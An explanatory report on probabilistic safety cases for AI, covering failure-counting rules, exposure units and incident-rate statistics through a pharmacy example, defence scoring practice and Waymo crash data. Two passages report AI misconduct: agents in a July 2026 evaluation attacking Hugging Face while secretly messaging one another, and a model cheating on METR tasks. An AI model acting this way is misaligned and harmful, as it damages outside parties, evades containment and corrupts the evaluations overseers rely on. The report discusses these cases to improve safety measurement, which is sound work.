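# Probabilistic Safety Cases for Deployed AI Systems and the Reliability Data Behind Them

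## Safety cases and the probabilities inside them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases, and in the last few years researchers and developers have started to write them for AI systems. Some of these arguments rest on probabilities, such as how often the system errs, how often a check misses the error, and how often harm follows. The writers must estimate these probabilities before the system goes into service. Afterwards, reliability data (the number of failures and the amount of use in which they occurred) can support or contradict the estimates.

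A much-cited definition of a safety case comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under this definition, a safety case argues that a system is safe for one application in one operating environment. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system therefore cannot simply reuse the safety case another hospital wrote for the same system.

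Safety cases are usually divided into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, and evidence as an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For a lift, the claim might be that the brake will hold a full cabin, and the evidence might be a load test. The argument, which a folder of test reports lacks, has to explain why a test on one day, at one load, supports a claim about every day of service.

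In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) apply safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They add objectives, which define "safe enough" (for instance, as a risk below some limit), and scope, which sets the conditions under which the argument holds. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

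### Where the practice comes from

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The change was part of a move from regulation by compliance, in which operators follow rules set by the regulator, to goal-based regulation, in which the regulator sets the goal and operators have to show how they meet it. The reasoning, according to Habli and colleagues, is that developers and operators know best how to reach a safety goal, and that prescriptive rules risk falling behind the technology in a fast-changing industry.

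Other industries adopted safety cases after accidents. Railways did so after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people.

How well safety cases work is less certain than their wide use suggests. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan drew attention to how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them on face validity, without conclusive evidence that they help. Buhl and colleagues say that practitioners mostly consider them effective, which is some evidence, but much weaker than a measured fall in accidents. This record is a good reason to favour safety cases that later facts can contradict.

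### Arguments from compliance, from inability and from risk

A guideline-based argument, in Lee and colleagues' terms, has two premises: the system adheres to a safety framework, and no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risk. An inability argument is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it or its user tried. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a frontier model, breaking the claim down into a list of dangerous capabilities and offering test results to show that the model has none of them. A threshold-based argument compares an estimate of the remaining risk with a limit. A probabilistic safety case is one that relies on a threshold-based argument.

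Operating experience tests compliance arguments, inability arguments and risk estimates differently. If a system that complies with every guideline harms someone each week, its developer has still complied. The harm does count against the premise that compliant systems are safe, but that premise doesn't include a limit on how much harm is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues would not accept compliance alone. They want a safety case to be about outcomes, so a developer who relies on a framework must also show why following it avoids unacceptable risk. One clear counterexample refutes an inability argument, while months without incident support it only weakly, since perhaps nobody tried to misuse the system. A risk estimate is a numerical prediction, so reviewers can find out whether it is wrong by a factor of two or a factor of twenty.

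That advantage depends on the number having a unit. Lee and colleagues illustrate threshold reasoning with a system that is acceptable because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below its owner's limit of 0.25. The score has no unit, such as events per month or per thousand uses, so no count of events could contradict it. The illustrative objective in Buhl and colleagues does have a unit. Under that objective, risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. But even a system a thousand times more dangerous than that limit would run for 10,000 years, on average, before the first such event. Operating data are useful only if the safety case contains quantities that have a unit and measure events common enough to count.

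Such safety cases are still scarce for AI. Of the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, at most 10% link their claims to monitoring in operation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Researchers disagree about this difficulty. Often there are also no defined limits to compare an estimate with. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts the lack of defined risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

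### Where the numbers sit

A safety case's risk model combines the probabilities of separate events into an estimate of harm. Nuclear engineers developed this approach. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the Reactor Safety Study, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

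An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a burst coolant pipe, and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that path's outcome. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of lower-level failures that could cause it, joined by AND where several must occur together and by OR where one is enough.

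This example and its numbers are invented. A pharmacy chain uses an AI system to draft instructions for repeat prescriptions. The system handles 1,000,000 requests a month, and a pharmacist checks every draft before it goes out. The initiating event is a draft with a wrong dose.

| Step | Assumed probability | Expected per month |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | – | 1,000,000 |
| The system drafts a wrong dose | 2 in 100,000 requests | 20 |
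| The pharmacist misses it | 5% of wrong drafts | 1 |
| The patient suffers serious harm | 10% of missed wrong drafts | 0.1 |

In symbols, the expected number of serious harms is

H = N × p × m × h

where N is the number of requests, p the probability of a wrong dose per request, m the probability that the pharmacist misses a wrong dose, and h the probability that a missed one causes serious harm. With the assumed values, H = 1,000,000 × 0.00002 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1 a month, or one serious harm in ten months on average. Safety engineers define risk by the probability and the severity of a hazard together, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes. The example holds severity fixed at "serious harm" and estimates only the frequency.

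The formula can also be used to calculate the highest AI error rate that meets a given safety target. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start from a safety target for the whole system and break it down into requirements on the machine-learning component. They suggest setting the top-level target by comparison with human performance or with systems that contain no AI. If the chain will tolerate 0.1 serious harms a month, and m and h are as assumed, the AI system may err at most 2 times in 100,000. If pharmacists miss 10% of wrong drafts, the same target allows only 1 error in 100,000.

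The 0.1 depends on the AI system and the pharmacist together, so testing the model alone cannot establish it. Habli and colleagues at the University of York build their BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") around this point. It combines a safety argument about the AI model, whether general-purpose or task-specific, with an argument about the wider system, including its monitoring and human oversight, and an ethical argument that weighs safety against values such as fairness and autonomy. In the pharmacy, m belongs to the argument about the wider system, so a developer who supplies only the model cannot vouch for it.

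The multiplication has a condition that is easy to overlook. Each probability after the first must apply to the cases that the earlier steps let through. Suppose half of the 20 wrong drafts contain gross errors, such as a tenfold dose, and half contain subtle ones. Pharmacists miss 1% of the gross errors and 9% of the subtle ones. A gross error that slips through causes serious harm 55% of the time, a subtle one 5% of the time. The pharmacists' average miss rate is then 5%, and the expected harm is

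10 × 0.01 × 0.55 + 10 × 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.1

just as in the table. But an analyst who took h from a study of wrong doses in general would find 30%, the average over gross and subtle errors, and would arrive at 0.3 serious harms a month. That is three times too many, because the pharmacist has already removed most of the errors that do the worst damage. With other numbers the mistake could as easily run in the dangerous direction.

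Each tree also covers only one initiating event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates a reactor's total frequency of core damage by adding up the results of all its event trees. The pharmacy would need more trees for drafts that name the wrong drug or the wrong patient, and an event that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. This is the main reason Jackson and colleagues consider the classical method a poor fit for AI without significant adaptation. The method assumes that engineers can list the ways a system can fail in advance, but a language model in an open-ended setting can fail in ways that hide the error. One adaptation they describe replaces point probabilities with bands of risk. Bands better reflect the uncertainty about novel hazards, but they are also harder to disprove with operating data. The classical method is easier to apply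 to a system with a single narrow task, such as the one in the pharmacy.

### Failure rates, failures on demand and two kinds of uncertainty

The table contains two types of numbers. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, measured in miles for a car, hours for a pump, and requests for the AI system. The usual estimate of the rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, so 20 wrong drafts in 1,000,000 requests give 2 per 100,000 requests.

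The probability of failure on demand is the share of demands on which a safeguard fails. It applies to safeguards that matter only when called upon, such as a relief valve or a pharmacist's check. The pharmacist reads a million drafts a month, but only the 20 with wrong doses are demands on her check. She misses one of them, so her probability of failure on demand is one in 20. Dividing that miss by all million drafts would wrongly give one in a million.

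Both types depend on the inputs the system receives in use. For a machine-learning classifier, Dong and colleagues estimate the probability of misclassifying an input drawn at random from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. If the pharmacy chain starts to send the system more prescriptions for children, whose doses often depend on body weight, p can rise even though nobody has changed the model.

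Even if every number in the table were exactly right, the number of wrong doses reaching patients would vary from month to month around an average of 1. If these errors occur independently, their monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, in which the probability of k events is e^(−μ) μ^k / k! when the average is μ. With μ = 1, about 37% of months have no such errors, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. A single month's count of zero or three is therefore only weak evidence about whether anything has gone wrong.

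The true rate is also unknown, since the 5% is an estimate and the real figure may be 3% or 10%. NRC training material calls chance variation aleatory uncertainty and ignorance epistemic uncertainty, and illustrates the difference with a relief valve. The number of times the valve operates before it fails is a matter of chance, while its true failure rate is a fixed quantity that engineers do not know. More data will reduce the ignorance, but the scatter from month to month will remain. NRC guidance also counts doubts about how analysts built the model as epistemic. The pharmacy's tree, for example, has no branch for patients who notice an odd dose and telephone before taking it. The chain does not know whether that omission matters, and a more precise value of m would not help it find out.

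### What operation can test

Nuclear regulators have long treated the probabilities in their risk models as provisional. In 2004 one office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked another to update the component failure probabilities in the commission's own plant models with recent data. The update used operating records from 1998 to 2002 and covered about 50 types of component and about 150 combinations of component and failure mode. Each combination has its own probability in the model, so a valve that sticks shut is counted separately from one that sticks open. Bayesian updating is the rule for how new data should change an old estimate.

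The pharmacy chain can do the same, since p, m and h are all assumptions about events that will or won't occur in its shops. The difficulty is in what the chain counts. Its most convenient record is the log of doses that pharmacists corrected. If the table is right, that log will contain about 19 entries a month, which is the 20 wrong drafts minus the one they don't correct. If the log does contain 19, the chain might take this as confirmation of the table.

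Yet the log would look the same if the system drafted 38 wrong doses a month and pharmacists missed half of them. Then 19 wrong doses would reach patients each month instead of 1, and with h unchanged, the expected number of serious harms would be 1.9 instead of 0.1. The log counts only the wrong drafts that somebody caught, while p refers to all wrong drafts and m to the share that nobody caught. To test either number, the chain has to find wrong drafts that its pharmacists let through, which first requires a written rule for what makes a draft wrong.

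## Rules for counting a failure

A counting rule specifies which events count as failures, how many failures each event counts as, and what kind they are. For the pharmacy chain, the rule "a draft is wrong if its dose is wrong" is incomplete because two careful reviewers could apply it to the same month of drafts and reach different totals. If a draft faithfully copies a doctor's mistake, one reviewer might count it and the other might leave it out because the mistake was the doctor's.

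A usable rule settles such disputes in advance. It must specify the system's function, since a failure is always a failure to do something in particular. It must also specify what counts as part of the system (does a fault in the patient database count?), how severe an error must be (does a dose that is off by 1% count?), and when the system counts as in use, so that staff training is excluded from the totals. Finally, it must cover how to merge repeats, who scores doubtful events, and what to do with old counts when the rule changes.

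### Failure scoring in defence

Military buyers have an older version of this practice. They often specify reliability as a number, such as an average distance between failures, so whether the equipment passes depends on how many failures are counted. The US Army's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 1-1-030 RAM-D and ILS Analysis* (2008) instructs test staff to obtain a document called the failure definition and scoring criteria, and to check that it precisely defines every type of failure that could occur in the test.

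Whether a single event counts as a failure can greatly change how long a test has to be. Suppose a vehicle has to average at least 4,900 miles between failures, a figure from one of the Army's examples, and the testers want 90% confidence that it does. If nothing fails, the test has to cover 2.3 times that distance, or about 11,300 miles. With one failure, it has to cover 4.0 times that distance, or 19,600 miles. Counting a worn brake shoe as that one failure would therefore add more than 8,000 miles of driving.

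These documents define failure in terms of a function and a situation. *MIL-S-62469(AT)*, a US specification for a semitrailer in the Patriot air defence system, defines failure as the inability to perform specified operational functions while the trailer is moving or the crew is setting it up. Under this definition, a fault that appears and disappears in a depot is not a failure.

Under the US standard *MIL STD- Failure Classification for Reliability Testing*, testers must report every failure and then class it as relevant or nonrelevant. Only relevant failures enter the reliability calculation or the decision to accept the equipment. A similar classification, called chargeability, assigns each event to a primary cause, such as the hardware, the software, the crew, the maintenance staff or the manuals. In development tests, the US Army normally counts only hardware and software failures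 against the reliability requirement, and reports crew errors for information. British practice is similar. *Data Classification*, a chapter of the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, defines chargeable failures as those the contractor is responsible for. The contractor is normally not responsible for equipment the buyer supplied, except where it connects to the contractor's equipment or where the installation makes it less reliable.

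Chargeability is a better counting rule for a contract than for a safety case, which covers the whole system. If the pharmacy chain's own database passes the wrong tablet strength to the AI system, the chain may have no claim against the developer, but the patient still gets the wrong dose. The supplier's total can leave out such a failure, but the total for the whole system has to include it.

The Army's scoring also allows one event to count in several totals. In one of its example tables, two vehicles together have 1 operational mission failure, 10 essential maintenance actions and 28 unscheduled maintenance actions. The mission failure is one of the 10, and all 10 are among the 28. The Army tells its staff to explain this overlap in the report so that nobody adds the three numbers together.

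Under the British manual, an "incident sentencing committee" of experienced people representing the interested parties decides what counts as a failure. A member of the defence ministry's project team chairs it, so the buyer presides rather than the contractor. The committee keeps a list of past decisions as precedents, to make later scoring quick and consistent. The manual also calls for the criteria to be fully defined before testing begins, when nobody yet knows whom a given definition will help. A developer that scores its own model's failures after the fact has neither outside scrutiny nor criteria fixed in advance.

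Some American specifications let a scoring conference remove a failure from the total once its members agree that a modification would have prevented it. Software developers may be tempted to do the same, since they can patch most bugs soon after finding them. The adjusted total may well be a fair estimate of how the repaired system will behave, but if the conference discards the original total, nobody can check later whether the repairs worked as well as its members expected.

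### Counting robotaxi crashes

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) applies a counting rule to an AI system in public use, Waymo's driverless cars, and compares their crash rate with that of human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supported the study and announced it in July 2026. The study uses the crash reports that companies have had to send since 2021 to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

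From July 2021 to December 2024, the companies filed 1,692 records. Many were duplicates, because companies sent updates on earlier reports and two companies often reported the same crash. General Motors also filed reports for Cruise, the robotaxi firm it owned, and the contractor that handled Waymo's test drivers did the same for Waymo. After merging the duplicates, the researchers had 977 separate incidents.

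They then excluded 239 incidents, or 24.5%. The vehicle was not on a public road in 88, the automation was not engaged in 107, and 76 were not really crashes (a parking gate coming down on the car, for example). Some incidents belonged to more than one group. They also excluded two more because the reports were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

The researchers left crashes in car parks and driveways out of the robotaxi count because they wanted to compare it with police records of human crashes, which typically omit them. In a safety case about the whole journey, a collision in a hotel driveway would be as relevant as one in the street. The researchers also made an exception to the requirement that the automation be engaged. If a human supervisor took over only to avoid an imminent collision, they still counted the crash as one with automation in operation. Otherwise, a crash would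 go uncounted if the supervisor grabbed the wheel a second before impact.

The severity threshold was the hardest part. For each of the 736 crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. The answer was yes if an airbag had deployed, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not enough by itself. Two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577, so the yes and maybe cases together make 159, or 22%.

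An earlier study by Teoh and Kidd (2017) asked only whether each crash was likely to meet the threshold for reporting to the police. The new question also accounts for crashes that drivers should report but don't. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were not reported to the police. One reason, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), is that drivers want to avoid higher insurance premiums.

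The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Of the 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 64 of them driverless. Waymo's driverless vehicles covered about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas and years was 4.06, which makes Waymo's 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, but based on only two crashes.

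How much of this depends on the threshold? The study's own tables contain enough to work it out.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that remained after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Every row uses the same cars, miles and crashes. The top row's comparison is unfair because it sets every crash a company had to report, however minor, against only the human crashes reported to police. The choice between the other two rows is less clear. Teoh and colleagues counted the "maybe" cases with the "yes" cases to be conservative, and they have some evidence that this was cautious. The federal reports mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of those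 coded "no". The coding therefore follows real police involvement fairly well, and the researchers think the true number of police-reported crashes may be lower than the one they used.

The judgement is still subjective, as they acknowledge. Companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the narratives, and a phrase such as "sustained minor damage" can describe a wide range of damage. A threshold based on outcomes, such as injury, requires less interpretation, and Waymo's rate was 81% lower on that measure. But 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody in them, so an injury threshold credits the driving system for some injuries that were avoided only because the cars were empty.

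Teoh and colleagues count crash involvements rather than crashes, so a collision between two human-driven cars adds two to the human total. This is the right choice for a rate per mile, because the mileage total also includes both cars. Comparing Waymo's involvements with a count of human crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are.

A crash can happen without the driving system failing. In 28 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo was standing still. Whether such a crash counts against a safety case depends on the claim in the case. If the claim is that the crash rate is below some limit, every crash counts, whoever caused it.

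### When the reporting threshold moves

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the companies' reporting rules on 16 June 2025. Before then, the operator of an automated vehicle had to report crashes with any amount of property damage. Now the operator must report a crash within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below $1,000, the operator has to report only if its vehicle was the only one in the crash or struck another vehicle or object.

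The exception for small crashes makes the rule lopsided. If a human driver backs into a stationary robotaxi and does $600 worth of damage, the robotaxi company no longer has to report the crash, but it does have to report one in which the robotaxi backs into the other car and does the same damage.

Waymo (2025) accepts that this asymmetry may be suitable for finding defects, but no human crash dataset has it. As a result, the company stopped publishing its comparison with human drivers for crashes with any property damage or injury. It expects no effect on its comparisons for injuries or airbag deployments, since operators must still report all of those. A fall in the raw number of reports after June 2025 is therefore not evidence that the cars became safer.

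Analysts can still combine old and new counts in one series by rescoring the old events under the new rule, provided the old records include the details that rule needs, such as the cost of the damage. They can't rescore the new data under the old rule, because companies no longer report minor damage such as a $600 scrape. This is a reason to record events broadly and apply the narrow definition when scoring them.

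NHTSA defines "engaged" broadly. The definition covers any time from 30 seconds before a crash until the crash is over, and it includes rejected attempts to switch the automation on. A crash therefore stays in the federal record even if the driver turns the system off 10 seconds before the collision. Because the list already contained the doubtful cases, Teoh and colleagues could then apply their narrower test of whether the automation was operating immediately before impact. NHTSA also requires companies to report alleged facts without waiting to verify them.

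Duplicate reports are less of a problem under the new order. According to NHTSA's Federal Register notice, several companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information about it. But NHTSA warns that the totals in some of its charts may exceed the number of crashes, for instance because one vehicle hit several objects.

Changing a rule can also introduce mistakes. Until October 2024, Waymo relied on one field in the federal form to decide whether a case involved an injury. It then began reviewing each case manually. The rates it published used the new method, but one column in its downloadable list of crashes still used the old one. When Waymo corrected the column, eight crashes changed from no injury to injury. Outsiders can trace this because Waymo keeps the earlier files online and logs what it changed in each release.

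### Many copies with one cause

Failures are harder to count for software agents than for cars, because a developer can run hundreds of copies of one model on the same task at the same time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested in a cyber-security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates frontier models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. This could count as one failure or about 700, and a risk model may have to include both counts.

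| Number in the risk model | What to count | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an evaluation leads to an attack | Attacks | 1 |
| Size of an attack once it has begun | Agents that take part | About 700 of 1,200 |
| Probability that the barrier around the agents fails | Barriers that give way | 1 if the agents shared a barrier, possibly more if they did not |

Mixing these up leads to badly wrong predictions. Suppose a developer runs 100 such evaluations with 1,200 agents each, and 700 agents attack in one of them and none in the other 99. An analyst who pools all the agents finds 700 attackers among 120,000, or 0.58%. If the analyst then treats the agents as independent, the model predicts about seven attackers in each evaluation, with no attackers less than once in a thousand evaluations. The average of seven is correct, but the prediction is wrong about all 100 evaluations and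 makes an attack by 700 agents look practically impossible.

The assumption of independence is a problem because copies of one model share their weights and often their instructions, so whatever leads one copy to misbehave is likely to affect others. These copies were also supposed to be isolated from each other, but METR found that they had been exchanging messages. The July event should therefore count as a single observation when estimating how often attacks start. To turn it into a probability, an analyst would need to know how many comparable evaluations passed without an attack, which can't be inferred from the number of agents.

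Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components together. Such failures are especially damaging to safety arguments that rely on a backup component. Suppose the pharmacy chain runs two copies of its AI system on every request and passes a draft on only if the two agree. Each copy drafts a wrong dose in 2 of 100,000 requests. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 4 requests out of 10 billion, or about once in 200 years at a million requests a month. But if 10% of wrong drafts come from something that misleads both copies in the same way, such as an ambiguous abbreviation, both are wrong in 2 requests per million. That is twice a month, or 5,000 times as often as if the errors were independent.

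Engineers call the shared portion, 10% here, the beta factor. It could easily be much higher for two copies of the same model. To estimate it, the chain needs to know how many individual drafts were wrong and which of them had a common cause. Reviewers lose the number of wrong drafts if they merge all those with one cause into a single failure, and they can't tell which failures are related if they list every draft without noting causes. They can keep both pieces of information by recording each copy's failure, linking it to an event, and reporting the number of failures and the number of events, as in the Army's nested totals.

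### Right results by forbidden means

A system can also reach the required result by breaking the rules of the task, and the scorer then has to decide whether to count that as a success. METR measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

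These are test scores rather than operational data, and METR did not regard them as robust, but the same choice about how to count cheating will come up in operation. Counting a cheated task as a success makes sense when measuring what the model can achieve. But if a safety case claims that the system works within its instructions, cheating has to count as a failure, even when the result is good. In the pharmacy, a system that copied last month's label without reading the new prescription would be right nearly every time, but it would print the wrong dose when a doctor changed it.

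### A counting rule for the pharmacy

The chain's rule for wrong doses might run as follows.

1. **Function.** A draft is wrong if a patient who followed it would take a different amount from the one on the prescription, or take it at different intervals.
2. **Boundary.** The system consists of the model and the software that carries prescriptions to it and drafts to the pharmacist. The doctor, the pharmacist and the patient are outside it.
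3. **Severity.** Differences in amount of 5% or less do not count. Reviewers mark an error as gross if the patient would take at least twice the prescribed amount, or at most half.
4. **Use.** Only drafts for real patients count, from the moment a pharmacist can open them. A later correction does not remove the failure.
5. **Repeats.** Each request counts as one failure at most. Failures with the same cause get the same cause number.
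6. **Decision.** Two pharmacists from other shops score each event without knowing whether their colleague caught it. If they disagree, a third decides, and they add the decision to a list of precedents. An event that nobody can settle counts as a failure.
7. **Changes.** Every total carries the version number of the rule. After a change, the chain rescores the past year or, if the records lack the necessary details, starts a new series.

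The chain will have to apply this rule to the drafts its pharmacists corrected and to a sample of those they approved.

In the first of three examples, a doctor types 50 mg instead of 5 mg, the system copies the 50, and the pharmacist notices and phones the surgery. The draft matches the prescription and the doctor is outside the boundary, so the system has not failed and the event does not count towards p, the probability of a wrong draft. The pharmacist's catch does not count towards m, the probability that she misses a wrong draft, because m covers only the system's errors. The chain should still log the event as an incident. Doctors' mistakes can also hurt patients, and they need their own event tree.

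In another month, a software update changes "once a week" to "once a day" in 240 drafts before anyone notices. Pharmacists correct 228, and the other 12 leave the shops. The software is inside the boundary, so the chain records 240 failures under one cause number. The estimate of harm should include all 240, since each draft could injure a different patient. But they are evidence of only one faulty update. If the chain treated the 240 as independent, the Poisson formula would predict about 240 more next month, give or take about 15, although the most likely number of such drafts is zero.

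Finally, suppose a pharmacist rejects a draft that doubles the dose, asks the system for a new one, and approves the new draft, which has the same error. The correction log would record a caught error. Under the rule, this is one missed failure, because there was one request and the wrong dose left the shop. If the chain counted drafts instead of requests, there would be two failures, one of them missed. Either method gives the correct total of one wrong dose reaching a patient, because one failure times a miss rate of 100% equals two failures times a miss rate of 50%. But if the chain multiplied the two failures from the draft count by the 100% miss rate from the request count, it would get two wrong doses.

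## Incident rates and the exposure behind them

Suppose the pharmacy chain's reviewers find 20 wrong drafts in a month's 1,000,000 requests. This exactly matches the incident rate (events divided by exposure) assumed in the safety case. The same system could easily have produced 15 or 26 wrong drafts that month, so the chain has to know how much the rate can vary by chance before it can treat the match as evidence.

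### How precise a rate is

The usual calculation assumes that failures occur independently and that the true rate, λ, stays constant. If we divide the exposure T into n equal pieces, each too small to contain more than one failure, then each piece contains a failure with probability λT/n, independently of the others. As n grows, the distribution of the total number of failures approaches a Poisson distribution with mean λT.

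The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so a count with mean λT has a standard deviation of √(λT). After x failures, the estimated rate is x/T and its standard error is about √x/T, or 1/√x of the rate. Relative precision therefore depends on the number of failures, and more exposure improves it only by producing more of them. With 20 failures, the standard error is about 22% of the rate, and halving that percentage would take 80 failures.

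For small counts, analysts use an exact interval instead of this approximation. If x failures are observed, the upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which x or more would. For 20 failures, the limits are expected counts of 12.2 and 30.9, so the chain's rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.1 per 100,000 requests. A month that matches the safety case exactly therefore doesn't rule out a failure rate 50% higher than the safety case claims.

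### What a clean record shows

After no failures at all, the estimated rate is zero, which is hardly ever the true rate. An upper bound is more useful. The probability of no failures in exposure T is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to a small probability α and solving for λ gives

λ = −ln(α) / T

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/T, which engineers call the rule of three. A million requests without a wrong draft would put the rate below 3 per million. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures over a record this long.

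The best-known use of this bound is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

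Even good fleets would often fail such a test. A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would have a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one with a fifth of the human rate would have a 55% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances needed for fleets that do have accidents.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
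|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That a fleet 20% better than humans is better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 8.8 billion miles figure follows from the standard error. Estimating a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires data on (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths, and at the human rate a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before that many occurred. If the fleet were only 5% better than human drivers, the figure for deaths in the last row would rise to 215 billion miles.

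Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figures suggest that safety is easier to demonstrate with evidence gathered after release, and for outcomes more common than death.

### Units of exposure

All these formulas need a unit of exposure over which the failure rate is roughly constant. Miles work fairly well for cars, but AI systems have several candidate units, and each can give misleading rates.

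| Unit | Where it works | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | Vehicles in similar traffic | A car waiting at a light covers no distance, but another car can still hit it |
| Requests | Short, similar jobs, as in the pharmacy | One request is a quick question, another starts a day of work |
| Conversation turns | Chat systems | Failures may concentrate late in long conversations |
| Agent-hours | Agents that work unattended | A faster model takes more actions per hour |
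| Tasks | Jobs with a clear end | Users hand over longer tasks as models improve |

Suppose a company's coding agent completes 10,000 half-hour tasks in a month and fails 20 times. After an upgrade, staff give it two-hour tasks, and it completes 10,000 of these in a month and fails 40 times. Failures have doubled from 2 to 4 per 1,000 tasks but halved from 4 to 2 per 1,000 agent-hours. For the safety case, the company should use the unit in which it forecasts future use, because the risk model multiplies the rate by that forecast. If it expects 10,000 tasks next month, whatever their length, it should use failures per task. If the tasks may get longer, failures per agent-hour will probably predict better.

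An incident rate also depends on what its numerator counts. Waymo points out that American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Because robotaxi rates count vehicles in crashes, comparing them with the crash rate would make a fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

Miles per crash can obscure the size of a safety improvement in a way that crashes per mile does not. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash adds 250,000 miles, as does going from 250,000 to 500,000, but the first change cuts crashes per mile by 25% and the second by 50%.

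### When the mix of use changes

An overall rate is a weighted average, R = Σ wᵢrᵢ, where rᵢ is the rate for one kind of use and wᵢ is its share of the exposure. R can change when only the weights change.

Suppose the pharmacy system drafts a wrong dose in 1 of 100,000 requests for adults and 11 of 100,000 for children, and children account for 10% of requests. The overall rate is 0.9 + 1.1 = 2 per 100,000. If the children's share doubles to 20%, the overall rate rises to 0.8 + 2.2 = 3 per 100,000, although the system is just as reliable for each group. The same shift can hide a real improvement. If the rates fell to 0.9 for adults and 10 for children while the children's share doubled, the overall rate would still rise to 2.7.

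In its data through March 2026, Waymo had 0.57 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.91 in Los Angeles. Phoenix's share of total miles fell from 37% in that data to 23% in April through June, while Los Angeles's share rose from 23% to 30%. Even if every city's crash rate had stayed the same, this shift and smaller ones in other cities would have raised the overall rate from 0.71 to 0.75.

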